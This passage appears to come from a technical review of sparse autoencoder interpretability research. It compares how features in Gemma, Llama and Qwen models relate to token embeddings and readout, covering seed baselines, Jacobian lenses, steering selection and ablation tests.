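The cutoff for each criterion is the median at one layer of the same model. This layer is about two thirds of the way through the model for the output projection and near the start for the input projection. One feature that passed has "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen" among its top tokens.

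| Model | Matrices | Pass, output projection | Pass, input projection | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Tied | 24.0% | 24.7% | Both high, then low, then high |
| Gemma-2-9B | Tied | 25.6% | 25.2% | Both high, then low, then high |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Untied | 20.8% | 8.9% | Output rises, input falls |

The percentages are averages over layers. In Llama, the output projection identifies almost no features in the first layers, but over 50% of them in the last. The share identified by the input projection starts very high and becomes negligible after the first third of the model.

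The shapes of these curves are more reliable than their heights. When Liu and Deng moved all the cutoffs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the average for Gemma-2-2B's output projection fell from 50.4% to 9.9%, but the ranking of the layers barely changed. A language model's labels, based only on each feature's top five tokens, mostly matched the classification (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83). That figure somewhat overstates the agreement, because the comparison left out borderline features and used only those that passed all three criteria or failed all three.

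The heights are also hard to compare between models. On the output side, the entropy cutoff for the Gemma models corresponds to an even spread over fewer than two tokens, while Llama's corresponds to about 18. On the input side, all three cutoffs correspond to an even spread over more than 99 of the 100 tokens, so a feature can pass with almost no token standing out. The input projection also doesn't normalize the encoder direction, so lengthening that direction would lower the entropy. Part of the input-side trend could therefore come from changes in encoder length between layers. Rescaling all encoder directions to the same length would settle whether it does.

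### Does tying cause the difference?

Liu and Deng attribute the contrast to whether the input embedding and unembedding matrices are tied. In their account, untied matrices lead the SAE to learn features that either recognize input tokens or predict output tokens.

Some of the contrast comes from the measurement itself. For example, an early feature might recognize "freezer", with both its directions resembling the input row for that word. In a tied model, this row is also the unembedding row, so the output projection lists "freezer" even if the model isn't about to predict it. In an untied model, the projection probably won't list it. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compared each token's input and output rows in several untied models and found them largely orthogonal. The same kind of early feature therefore passes the output test in Gemma but fails it in Llama.

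Counting a Llama feature whenever it passes either test makes the two models look much more alike. The count is high in the early layers, where many features pass the input projection test, and in the late layers, where many pass the output projection test. Around layer 11, both pass rates are below 1%. The result is the same U-shape as Gemma's, with a deeper trough. The data are therefore compatible with both models having similar features, and the projections can separate input features from output features only when the embedding and unembedding are different matrices.

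The SAEs differ too. In the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, a feature's encoder and decoder directions have an average cosine of about 0.8, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. In Llama Scope the cosine is much lower at every depth. This gives Llama's two projections a second reason to disagree, and one that comes from the SAE rather than from the model's token matrices. (Part of the gap in cosines may come from the choice of frame.)

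Other evidence suggests that how an SAE is trained can change what its features do. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features tied to one token and its variants. In two Gemma models, they paired 627 Gemma Scope features with features for the same tokens from SAEs trained with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK. Removing a BatchTopK feature disturbed the token's score in later layers more than removing its Gemma Scope counterpart. The sparsity rule alone can't explain this, because an experiment that varied only that rule found the opposite difference. Other differences in training, such as the text or the dictionary size, may be the cause.

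The case for tying as the explanation thus rests on one untied model, which comes from a different family than the tied ones and whose SAEs come from a different collection. A controlled test would need two models with the same architecture and training data, one tied and one untied, and SAEs trained on both with the same recipe and several random seeds. The two OLMo-1B models that Lopardo and colleagues compared come close, although their training data differed. A first step that needs less compute would be to train several kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B. If the two curves persist despite large changes in encoder–decoder alignment, the choice of SAE is an unlikely explanation.

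### What removing a feature tests

To test whether the output projection predicts a real effect, Liu and Deng removed up to 100 semantic features from each of 16 layers, eight in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they ran the model on the text that activates it most, cut off at the peak, and subtracted the feature's contribution z·d from the residual stream. They then measured the change in the logit of the feature's top token. As a control, they did the same with a non-semantic feature from the same layer that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length.

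Removing the semantic feature moved the logit more than removing the control did in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 logits for semantic features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. In Gemma the effect was smallest at layer 20 and largest at layer 40, close to the output.

The control makes the difference look larger than it is. The control feature is scored on the semantic feature's top token, which it has no particular reason to affect. The pairs are also matched on the length of d but not on the activation z, and the semantic feature is at its peak while the control just happens to be active. Semantic features also changed the whole next-token distribution more, which addresses the first problem but not the second. Features have much smaller effects away from their peaks. Cho and colleagues averaged over all positions where a feature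 was active. For Gemma Scope features tied to single tokens in Gemma-2-2B, the token's logit fell by 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter.

Removing a feature tests only the output projection. The experiment deletes z·d after the SAE has used the encoder direction to compute z, so any encoder direction that gave the same z would produce the same result. The Llama experiments also start at layer 16, well after the layers where the input projection finds most of its features.

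Testing the input projection requires changing the text instead, and checking whether a feature's top tokens activate it more than equally common tokens do. Cho and colleagues ran a related test on 2,872 Llama Scope features whose decoder directions were close to a row of W_E, and found that each was active on the matching token at least once in 4,096 passages. This test is weak because it required only one activation, and it involves the decoder direction, so it supports the input projection only indirectly.

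### Descriptions based on what a feature promotes

Most automatic descriptions of SAE features are generated by a language model given the texts on which a feature is most active. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these with descriptions that a language model generates from the feature's 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens under the output projection.

They tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first group produced the higher average activation. For the output test, they generated text while amplifying the feature, and a language model had to pick that text from a set that included two others produced with random features, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

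| Residual features from | Activating texts: input test | Activating texts: output test | Output projection: input test | Output projection: output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 56.6% | 49.2% | 50.1% | 56.5% |
| GPT-2 small | 44.4% | 44.1% | 23.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.3% | 71.8% | 18.2% | 64.2% |

Activating texts described the input side better in all three models. The output projection was expected to describe the output side better, but did so only in Gemma. Combining these two sources with a third, the tokens whose logits change most when the feature is amplified, gave better results than any single source. For Gemma's residual features, one such combination scored 66.6% on the input test and 64.9% on the output test.

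The two descriptions of a feature often differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them for 100 Gemma features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output description was a more general version of the other. For another 23, each description covered a different part of a joint meaning, and for the remaining 13, the two had no clear relation. One feature with a joint meaning is active on political events and milestones, and it promotes words for days, weeks and months.

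Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried the input projection but didn't adopt it. For Llama, 16% of the descriptions based on it passed the input test, compared with 27% of those based on the output projection. With only 64 features, the confidence intervals overlap widely, and because the sample covered all layers, the comparison could easily have missed an advantage in the early layers.

The output projection can also suggest what activates a feature. Of the sampled Gemma-2-2B residual features that a public database listed as never active, 62% became active on at least one prompt built from the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. Each feature got about 1,600 attempts, so measuring how much the projection helped would require a comparison with prompts of random tokens.

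### Choosing features for steering

In a tied model, neither projection can tell whether a feature recognizes "freezer" or predicts it. Data from running the model can. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, define two scores based on the 20 highest tokens in a feature's output projection:

- The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20.
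- The output score measures how probable the best-ranked of those 20 tokens becomes after the prompt "In my experience," when the feature is strongly amplified.

They scored 100 features per layer in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, this pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. The left arm of Gemma's U-shape therefore seems to consist mainly of features that detect tokens, as in Llama.

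Relying on the token list alone can mislead researchers, as one layer-8 feature in Gemma-2-2B shows. Its top tokens are all forms of "primary", and its input score is 0.82, but its output score is practically zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school" over and over, as if the previous word were "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

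Features with high output scores are better for steering. Arad and colleagues tested this on AxBench, a benchmark that rates how well steered text expresses the intended concept, reads fluently and follows instructions. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average rating from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. These are 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold gains over their own unfiltered runs. The two- to threefold gain they report is relative to the benchmark's original SAE results of 0.191 and 0.140. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

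### Features that direct attention

About three quarters of Gemma's features fail the criteria for coherent tokens. Some may be partition features, which affect half the vocabulary and so have no small group of top tokens. Others may affect computation inside the model, for example by changing which earlier positions an attention layer attends to.

An attention head scores each earlier position by the dot product of that position's key with the current query. Liu and Deng pass a feature's decoder direction through the next layer's normalization and then through a head's query or key matrix. If feature i contributes the query q_i and feature j the key k_j, each per unit of activation, then together they change the attention score by about

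z_i z_j (q_i · k_j) / √m

where m is the number of entries in a query or key.

Suppose that in "The keys to the cabinet", one feature at "cabinet" signals that a verb is due and another at "keys" marks the main subject. Both have activation 1, with q = (2, 0, 0, 0) and k = (3, 0, 0, 0). The score for "keys" rises by 6/√4 = 3, which multiplies its attention weight relative to every other position by e³, or about 20. The head can then copy the subject's grammatical number to "cabinet", where it helps the model choose "are". Neither feature has to promote "are" directly or respond to a particular word.

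To find such features, Liu and Deng let all the features in a dictionary compete as keys. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten keys receive more than 95% of its attention. By this measure, 54% of the features in Gemma-2-9B are query specialists, compared with 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's dictionary is twice as large, which makes it harder for ten keys to dominate. The competition is also artificial, because only a small fraction of the features are active at once in real text.

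Experiments on real text support the classification. In 93% to 100% of pairs, removing a query specialist changed the predicted head's attention more than removing a control feature did, typically by a factor of about 100. As before, the controls' activations aren't matched, which weakens the comparison. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) examines the same kind of query–key product for crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but cover several layers at once. Most of the products were small, but in one example a single pair of features interacted far more strongly than any other.

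Liu and Deng also compared attention scores between semantic features and the rest. In both Gemma models, the features without coherent tokens had higher scores in most layers and made up most of the highest-scoring features. Llama's later layers showed the same pattern. In its early layers, features that recognize input tokens could have higher scores, possibly because the model is still combining neighbouring tokens.

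## Testing whether two dictionaries found the same features

Two SAEs trained on the same vectors that differ only in random seed can disagree on more than half of their features. Some disagreement between a residual dictionary and a readout dictionary is therefore inevitable, so the test should measure whether they disagree more than two runs of the same training would.

| Step | What to do | What failure looks like |
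|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the frame | Note whether the model ties its matrices, where the gain sits, and whether the rows are centred | States multiplied by rows don't give the model's logits |
| 2. Measure the seed baseline | Retrain each SAE with new seeds and compare the runs within each space | Repeat runs agree barely more than unrelated features do |
| 3. Carry residual features to the readout | Apply a lens to their decoder directions | Lenses fitted on different texts give different answers |
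| 4. Compare tokens and logits | Compare the tokens each feature promotes, and take dot products | The overlap is no higher than for random pairs |
| 5. Remove the feature | Delete the residual feature at its own layer and run the rest of the model | The expected readout feature changes no more than the others |

### Recording the frame

If a model's embedding and unembedding are tied, meaning they share the same weights, a residual-stream feature that only detects "freezer" can still match the unembedding feature for that word.

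One can check the gain and the centring by multiplying some final hidden states by the rows the SAE trained on and comparing the results with the model's logits (before any cap). He et al. ran a similar check on Qwen3.5-9B, capturing the vectors just before the unembedding, and reproduced the logits up to rounding. With centred rows, all the logits at one position should be off by the same constant. If the error at one position varies across the vocabulary, the gain is probably missing or counted twice.

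### How far two activation SAEs agree

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They trained each SAE on the same data in the same order and varied only the random starting weights.

Each SAE numbers its features arbitrarily, so the features first need pairing. Picking the nearest neighbour can give two features the same partner. Suppose features A1 and A2 have these cosines with features B1 and B2 from another run:

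| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

B1 is the nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, which totals 1.6, while the other pairing totals 1.0. Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

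By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Nearest neighbours gave almost the same result as the Hungarian algorithm and need less computation. EleutherAI, where both researchers work, reported in an earlier post that exact pairing of dictionaries with 131,000 features took eight hours and over 300 GB of memory. The same post gave 53% instead of 42% for what appears to be the same Pythia experiment, so a single percentage is only a rough baseline.

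The overlap depends on how the SAEs are trained. It fell with wider dictionaries and more active features per vector, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found over 90% agreement between smaller L1 dictionaries.

Many of the unshared features are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given this description could distinguish texts that activated the feature from texts that didn't with 86.5% accuracy, yet the feature's closest match in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. With nine runs instead of two, about 35% of a run's features still had no counterpart in any other run. A concept missing from one dictionary may be missing only because of the random seed.

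The baseline also has to come from the same place in the model. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) found that SAEs trained on the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output capture different features even within one layer. The repeat runs also need different seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which may explain why other researchers could match its features across adjacent layers.

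### How far two readout SAEs agree

He and colleagues retrained their readout SAE for Qwen3.5-2B with three seeds at each of two sizes. They compared groups of tokens instead of directions. For example, they pooled the top tokens of the features that most favoured "bug" over "insect", then did the same for the features that most favoured "insect".

The target tokens were those that two SAE runs both found for the same side of a comparison. A third run recovered 72% to 75% of them, depending on the dictionary's size. Weighted nearest neighbours, which need no SAE, recovered 43% to 49%, and groups from unrelated comparisons recovered less than 2%. This test somewhat favours the SAE, because the target tokens came from other SAEs of the same kind.

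The 72–75% figure also covers only tokens that two runs had already found. The full groups overlap much less. Their average Jaccard overlap, the number of tokens in both groups divided by the number in either, was 0.21 for the larger dictionaries and 0.24 for the smaller ones. If two groups are the same size, that means they share only 35% to 39% of each group's tokens.

He and colleagues also compared individual features by their 12 top tokens. A feature's best single match in another run typically had a Jaccard overlap of 0.32 to 0.43, or about six or seven shared tokens, compared with 0.06 for random groups. Up to three features from the other run together recovered 83% to 90% of the 12 tokens, compared with 25% by chance. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from runs dividing the same tokens among features differently.

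Comparing directions shows weaker agreement. In the larger dictionaries, the matched features had an average decoder cosine of only 0.31 to 0.34. Most of them would fall below Paulo and Belrose's cutoff of 0.7, even though many of the token groups recur.

Preprocessing can affect the results as much as the seed does. The dictionary that He et al. released used an earlier version of their preprocessing, and it recovered only 36% of the tokens that at least two of the three newer runs had found.

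### Why a mismatch needs a baseline

Suppose a test finds readout partners for 30% of residual features. If a second residual SAE matches 32% of them under the same test, the 70% without readout partners are not evidence that the two spaces differ, because retraining on the same space leaves almost as many unmatched. If the second SAE matches 90%, variation between training runs can't explain most of the mismatch.

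The baseline and the comparison between spaces must use the same test. Paulo and Belrose's 42% comes from cosines within one space, and a cosine between a residual decoder direction and a readout direction has no fixed meaning. If the comparison between spaces uses token groups, the baseline must too, with both residual SAEs going through the same lens.

### Is there one correct set of features?

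Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that training longer or using a bigger dictionary would not make both SAEs arrive at one true set of features. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete, and made of parts that don't divide further. The seed experiments count against uniqueness, and Leask and colleagues tested the other two properties.

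Stitching tests completeness by inserting single features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. The reconstruction improves if the smaller SAE lacked that information, and gets worse if it already represented it, because the sum then counts it twice. For GPT-2 small, features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. An SAE with 1,536 features had 657 such features relative to one with 768. One of them was a feature for "make sure", whose closest matches in the smaller dictionary had cosines of about 0.3.

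The cutoff doesn't transfer between models. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma Scope, based on exploratory analysis.

To test whether the first SAE's features divide further, a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, was trained on their decoder directions. The training data was a fixed list of 49,152 vectors, so it resembles an unembedding more than a collection of activations. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, Germany, and words beginning with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts don't fully account for the features.

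Sparsity is one reason for such combinations. An SAE can describe three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. With nine features, one for every combination, only one is active. Both dictionaries hold the same information, but no feature in one exactly matches a feature in the other. A residual and a readout dictionary of different sizes could differ in this way even if they described the same concepts, so it makes sense to repeat the comparison at several sizes and to let one feature match a small group of features.

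### Carrying a residual feature to the readout

A residual feature from a middle layer must be translated before it can be compared with readout features, and fitted lenses can do this. The tuned lens learns a linear map and offset by matching the model's final predictions. The Jacobian lens multiplies the activation r_ℓ by J_ℓ, an average of derivatives.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens. A small change to the activation at position t changes the last layer's residual stream at t and at every later position t′. The derivative measures this change, and the lens averages it over positions and about a thousand prompts:

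J_ℓ = average of ∂r_final(t′) / ∂r_ℓ(t), for t′ ≥ t

For a feature with decoder direction d_j, the product J_ℓ d_j is thus the average effect of adding a little of the feature. Its dot product with a readout feature f_i, including the gain once, is

T_ij = f_i · (g ⊙ J_ℓ d_j)

which extends the earlier dot-product comparison to middle layers. Because the average includes later positions, it can pick up a plural feature at "keys" that raises "are" only after "cabinet".

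The tuned lens is less suitable for this purpose because its matrix is trained to predict which final predictions tend to accompany an activation, not what adding a direction would cause. On prompts that need an unstated intermediate step, its top tokens tend to be the final answer rather than the intermediate result.

The Jacobian lens has limits too. If a feature raises "are" in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, the average effect is zero. The readings were also mostly noise in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, so a missing match for a feature from those layers could be a failure of the lens.

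#### The fitting text changes the result

He and colleagues fitted Jacobian lenses for Ministral-3-8B on 100 English or 100 Chinese texts, then applied them to identical activations from 80 prompts. They fitted two lenses per language on separate texts, so the difference between lenses for the same language serves as a baseline for the difference between languages. They also split each lens's top-token score into contributions from readout features and recorded the feature with the largest absolute contribution.

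| | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Different top token** | | | | |
| English and Chinese | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Two English lenses | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Two Chinese lenses | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| **Same dominant feature** | | | | |
| English and Chinese | 44% | 78% | 76% | 66% |
| Two English lenses | 96% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Two Chinese lenses | 84% | 95% | 99% | 99% |

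The English and Chinese rows show the first of two such pairs, and the second pair gave nearly the same results. Lenses fitted on different languages gave different top tokens on 64% to 100% of prompts, compared with 1% to 10% for lenses fitted on the same language.

Some of these disagreements are between translations. One Chinese prompt says that the capital of China is Beijing and asks for the capital of the UK. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave 伦敦, Chinese for London. The same readout feature dominated both scores. Among all cases where the two lenses disagreed on the top token, the dominant feature was the same in 44% of cases on Qwen and 60% to 61% on Ministral.

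A wrong language therefore explains only part of the disagreement. When He and colleagues compared the contributions of all readout features, the average cosine was about 0.70 between languages and 0.98 to 0.99 between Ministral lenses fitted on the same language. Pairs of different concepts from the same kind of task had cosines below 0.10. Readout features vary less between lenses than top tokens do, but a link between a residual feature and a readout feature should still appear with lenses fitted on at least two kinds of text. More text of the same kind doesn't seem to be enough, since the lenses on Qwen disagreed by a similar amount when each was fitted on 300 texts.

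### Comparing tokens, logits and activity

The carried direction gives every token a score, and one can compare the highest-scoring tokens with a readout feature's top tokens. Random pairs of features show how much overlap to expect by chance.

Features can also be matched by where in a text they are active, which doesn't require shared coordinates. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared Pythia-70M and Mamba-130M this way, although they have different architectures and vector lengths. It recorded where each SAE's features were active in the same 10 million tokens of text and compared the positions. Readout features have codes for vocabulary entries, not for positions in a text, but the dot product h · f_i gives each one a value at every position. One can then check whether this value is high where the residual feature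 is active. This test would distinguish two features that promote the same words in different contexts, which the token test would count as a match.

### Confirming the link by ablation

A lens only estimates a residual feature's effect, so the last step is to remove the feature at its own layer, run the remaining layers, and use the readout dictionary to split the change in the final logits into features. The controls should be other residual features from the same layer with contributions of the same size, so that both activation and decoder length match.

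The split is necessary because opposing effects can cancel, so the logit difference alone can hide a strong link to particular features. In Qwen3.5-2B, after "The source has not been checked yet. The appropriate next action is to", the final layer increases the lead of "verify" over "assume" by only 0.7 logits. He and colleagues found that readout features for verifying and checking contribute 3.5 logits at this layer, but other features, including those for "assume" and similar verbs, cancel most of that contribution.

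The ablation test fails if the logits change through unrelated readout features or if the controls have the same effect. In either case, the token match was probably a coincidence or an artefact of the lens.

### An invented comparison from start to verdict

This example tests whether a middle-layer residual feature for plural subjects matches a readout feature for plural verbs ("are", "have", "do"). The numbers are invented, and the vectors have two entries to keep the arithmetic short.

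The model's embedding and unembedding matrices are untied. The rows of the unembedding matrix W_U are centred, and the gain (1, 2) is separate from W_U. Multiplying the states by these rows gives the model's logits up to a constant.

In repeat runs with different seeds, the best match for the readout feature shares 7 of its 12 top tokens, a Jaccard overlap of 7/17 = 0.41. The residual feature reappears in both repeats, with 9 of the 12 tokens it promotes unchanged.

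The residual direction is d = (1, 0) and the readout direction is f = (0, 1), so their raw cosine is 0. An English Jacobian lens maps d to (0.5, 1). The gain doubles the second coordinate, giving (0.5, 2), whose dot product with f is 2. A Chinese lens maps d to (0.5, 0.8), which the gain turns into (0.5, 1.6), so the dot product with f is 1.6.

**Tokens and logits.** The carried feature and the readout feature share 5 of their 12 top tokens, an overlap of 5/19 = 0.26. Random pairs usually share none. The residual feature's activation is 6, the normalization divides by 4, and the readout coefficients are 0.8 for "are" and 0 for "is". If the carried direction is at right angles to the current vector, the English lens predicts that the feature raises "are" over "is" by

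(6/4) × 2 × 0.8 = 2.4 logits

and the Chinese lens predicts 1.9.

Ablating the residual feature lowers the logit difference by 2.1 on average. The readout feature for plural verbs accounts for 1.6 of that drop. Ablating matched controls lowers the difference by 0.1.

The residual feature is active on every word between a plural subject and its verb. The hidden state has a large dot product with f at only 15% of these positions, mostly just before a verb.

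The residual feature supports the readout feature, but the two are different. The residual feature represents the subject, and the readout feature raises the logits of a group of verbs. We would have missed the connection if we had relied on the raw cosine, which is 0, and overestimated it if we had looked only at token overlap.

Comparing whole dictionaries requires running the same test on many features. Suppose 12% of residual features have a match in the unembedding dictionary, while 60% have one in a second residual SAE trained with a different seed. The residual and unembedding dictionaries then differ far more than a change of seed can explain. If only 15% have a match in the second residual SAE, the results vary too much between seeds for the test to show a difference.

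### No direct comparison so far

A literature search in December 2026 turned up no study that trains both dictionaries on one model and matches them directly.

The closest result comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which used the Jacobian lens to map each token's unembedding row back to a middle layer, as a row of W_U J_ℓ. Only a small fraction of SAE features had decoder directions aligned with these mapped rows or sparse combinations of them. The other features mostly concerned low-level syntax and bookkeeping. In a related analysis of the activations, sparse combinations of the mapped rows explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions did.

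This suggests that most residual features have no close counterpart in the readout, but the evidence is limited because the comparison used one vector per token, not learned features that tokens share. Also, the carried rows are used to read a state, while decoder directions are added to it, so their alignment depends on the coordinate frame. In practice, the carried rows also work as directions to add. When the experimenters swapped one concept's row for another's, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

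Much of the material for a direct test exists for Pythia-160M, whose embedding and unembedding matrices are untied. Paulo and Belrose have released their activation SAEs, trained with several seeds, and He et al. have released a dictionary of the model's readout across 32 checkpoints. The test would still need readout SAEs for the final checkpoint, trained with several seeds, and lenses fitted on more than one kind of text.
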